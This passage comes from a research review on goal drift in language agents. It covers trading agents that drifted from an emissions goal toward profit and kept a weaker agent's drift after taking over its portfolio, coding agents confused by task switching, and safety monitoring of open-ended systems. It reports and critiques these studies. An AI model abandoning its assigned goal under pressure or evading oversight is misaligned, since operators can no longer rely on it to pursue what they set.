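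In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and it was only slightly slow to sell the old ones after 64 quarters of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The agents generally drifted more by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying new ones that didn't suit the goal.

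Arike and colleagues suspect that drift comes from pattern-matching, in which an agent continues the behaviour that already fills its context. They first tested whether a long context alone could cause drift by replacing the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings.

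That fits pattern-matching, but most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copied the random strings couldn't trade, so it would get the maximum score. The test therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that does nothing useful.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None drifted during 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. Each model then took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models with extra reasoning resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.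 In a longer test that also included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

This is stronger evidence that earlier behaviour matters, because the same models had resisted similar pressure when they started from scratch. But a model that takes over also inherits a portfolio of the wrong stocks. In the longer test, the models that failed to recover spent new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. GPT-5-mini consistently recovered from pressure only when the instructions made clear that its budget included stocks it already held. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from unclear instructions.

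The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues note that a model's existing values could affect such results, and they ran each of these experiments only five times.

If pattern-matching causes goal drift, then drift is close to the opposite of seeking novelty. A novelty bonus makes repeated behaviour less attractive, whereas pattern-matching makes an agent more likely to repeat an action the more often it has taken it.

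### Returning to unfinished code

An agent can also have trouble with a task after a switch it didn't choose. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on 200 main tasks, each under two conditions. The agent either worked through the main task's requests without interruption or received requests for four other unfinished tasks from the same project between them. Every task kept its own copy of the code, so partial work was safe, but all the requests shared one conversation. The table shows the percentage of main tasks solved.

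| Model | Uninterrupted | With switching | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5 | 38.0 | 14.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.0 | 34.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.5 | 41.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5 | 23.0 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |

The average gap was 11.5 points. It was 8.1 points when the other tasks involved nearby parts of the code and 14.9 when they didn't, though these two groups contained different main tasks. Chang and colleagues selected the tasks partly based on earlier runs, so the average may not apply to ordinary coding work.

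Records of the agents' work suggest that they confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they still had to do. In one case, an agent planned to submit changes from several tasks when it should have submitted changes from only one. This resembles detachment in that the agent can't properly resume unfinished work, but here it lacks information about the task rather than a reward along the way back.

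Chang and colleagues built a tool that shows the agent only the history relevant to its current task and a short summary of its progress. When agents switched tasks, the tool raised the success rate from 31.5% to 47.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 43.0% to 48.5% for GLM-5.3. Performance without interruptions changed by no more than half a point.

### Telling novelty from other causes

The trading and coding experiments gave agents no novelty bonus, although developers may have used one when they trained the models. Pressure, earlier behaviour, unclear instructions and confusion between tasks can all explain what happened, so leaving a task doesn't show that an agent was seeking novelty. A runtime monitor such as LivePlan can detect that an agent has left its task, but it can't identify the cause.

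A better test would change only how familiar the alternative is. Suppose a coding agent is told that two folders are useless for its task, and it has already read one of them. If it repeatedly left its work for the unread folder but not the other, and stopped once it had read both, novelty would be a plausible cause. Researchers would have to keep competing goals and earlier examples of leaving a task out of the agent's context.

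Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a further test for agents with a known intrinsic reward. Researchers would offer the agent actions that are similarly useful for the task, see whether it prefers the more informative one, and check whether that preference disappears when the intrinsic reward is turned off.

### Systems with no fixed task

Open-ended systems have no final task and keep producing new things, such as skills, programs or scientific hypotheses. Voyager, for example, is a language agent that explores Minecraft by setting itself new goals and storing the skills it learns. The risk of abandoning required work barely applies to such a system, but it can still start a forbidden activity.

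Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that these systems pose distinct safety problems. They adopt a definition with two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for an observer who has stopped learning, there will always be a later product that is harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** an observer who has seen more of the system's history predicts its later products better.

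They conclude from the novelty condition that nobody can reliably foresee whether later products will be safe. For example, a system that makes ever newer scientific discoveries might produce the recipe for a dangerous virus. They add that an open-ended system has no explicit reward function to help people forecast its behaviour. Its goals may also change as it develops, so early safety test results can become outdated. Parts that are harmless on their own may cause harm together, and small early differences can grow until the cause of an outcome is hard to trace.

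The argument that novelty leads to danger needs more support. The novelty condition concerns an observer who has stopped learning, but a human overseer can keep watching. The learnability condition implies that this improves their predictions, though it doesn't guarantee that they become good enough. Unpredictable products can also be harmless, such as an endless stream of new melodies. The argument is more convincing for a system that can act in the world or produce dangerous knowledge, because a single bad product could do serious harm.

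Knowing the reward may also help less than Sheth and colleagues suggest. Metoyer designed the needs-based reward and still mispredicted several of its effects.

Sheth and colleagues propose human oversight, lightweight monitors that pass suspicious cases to more resource-intensive ones, fixed rules, and limits on how far new products may depart from familiar ones. They also claim, based on examples rather than measurements, that a system can't have speed, novelty and safety at once. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' tests give mixed evidence on this claim, since the safety policy made the cart reach fewer of its goals but didn't have that effect on the drone.

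Sheth and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and under their definition an ordinary language agent with a fixed task is not open-ended. The trading simulations therefore provide only indirect evidence. Models that resisted pressure when working alone sometimes drifted after taking over from a weaker agent, so passing one safety test doesn't guarantee passing another. But the models had not changed between the two tests, whereas the claim about open-ended systems is that earlier tests become inadequate as the systems develop.

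*Position*, a version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues more strongly that safety must come before deployment and that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to be enough on their own. To test whether open-ended systems pose a distinct safety problem, researchers could give an open-ended system and a fixed-task system the same language model, tools and restrictions, then repeat the same safety tests on both over time. If the early results became unreliable sooner for the open-ended system, that would support the claim.
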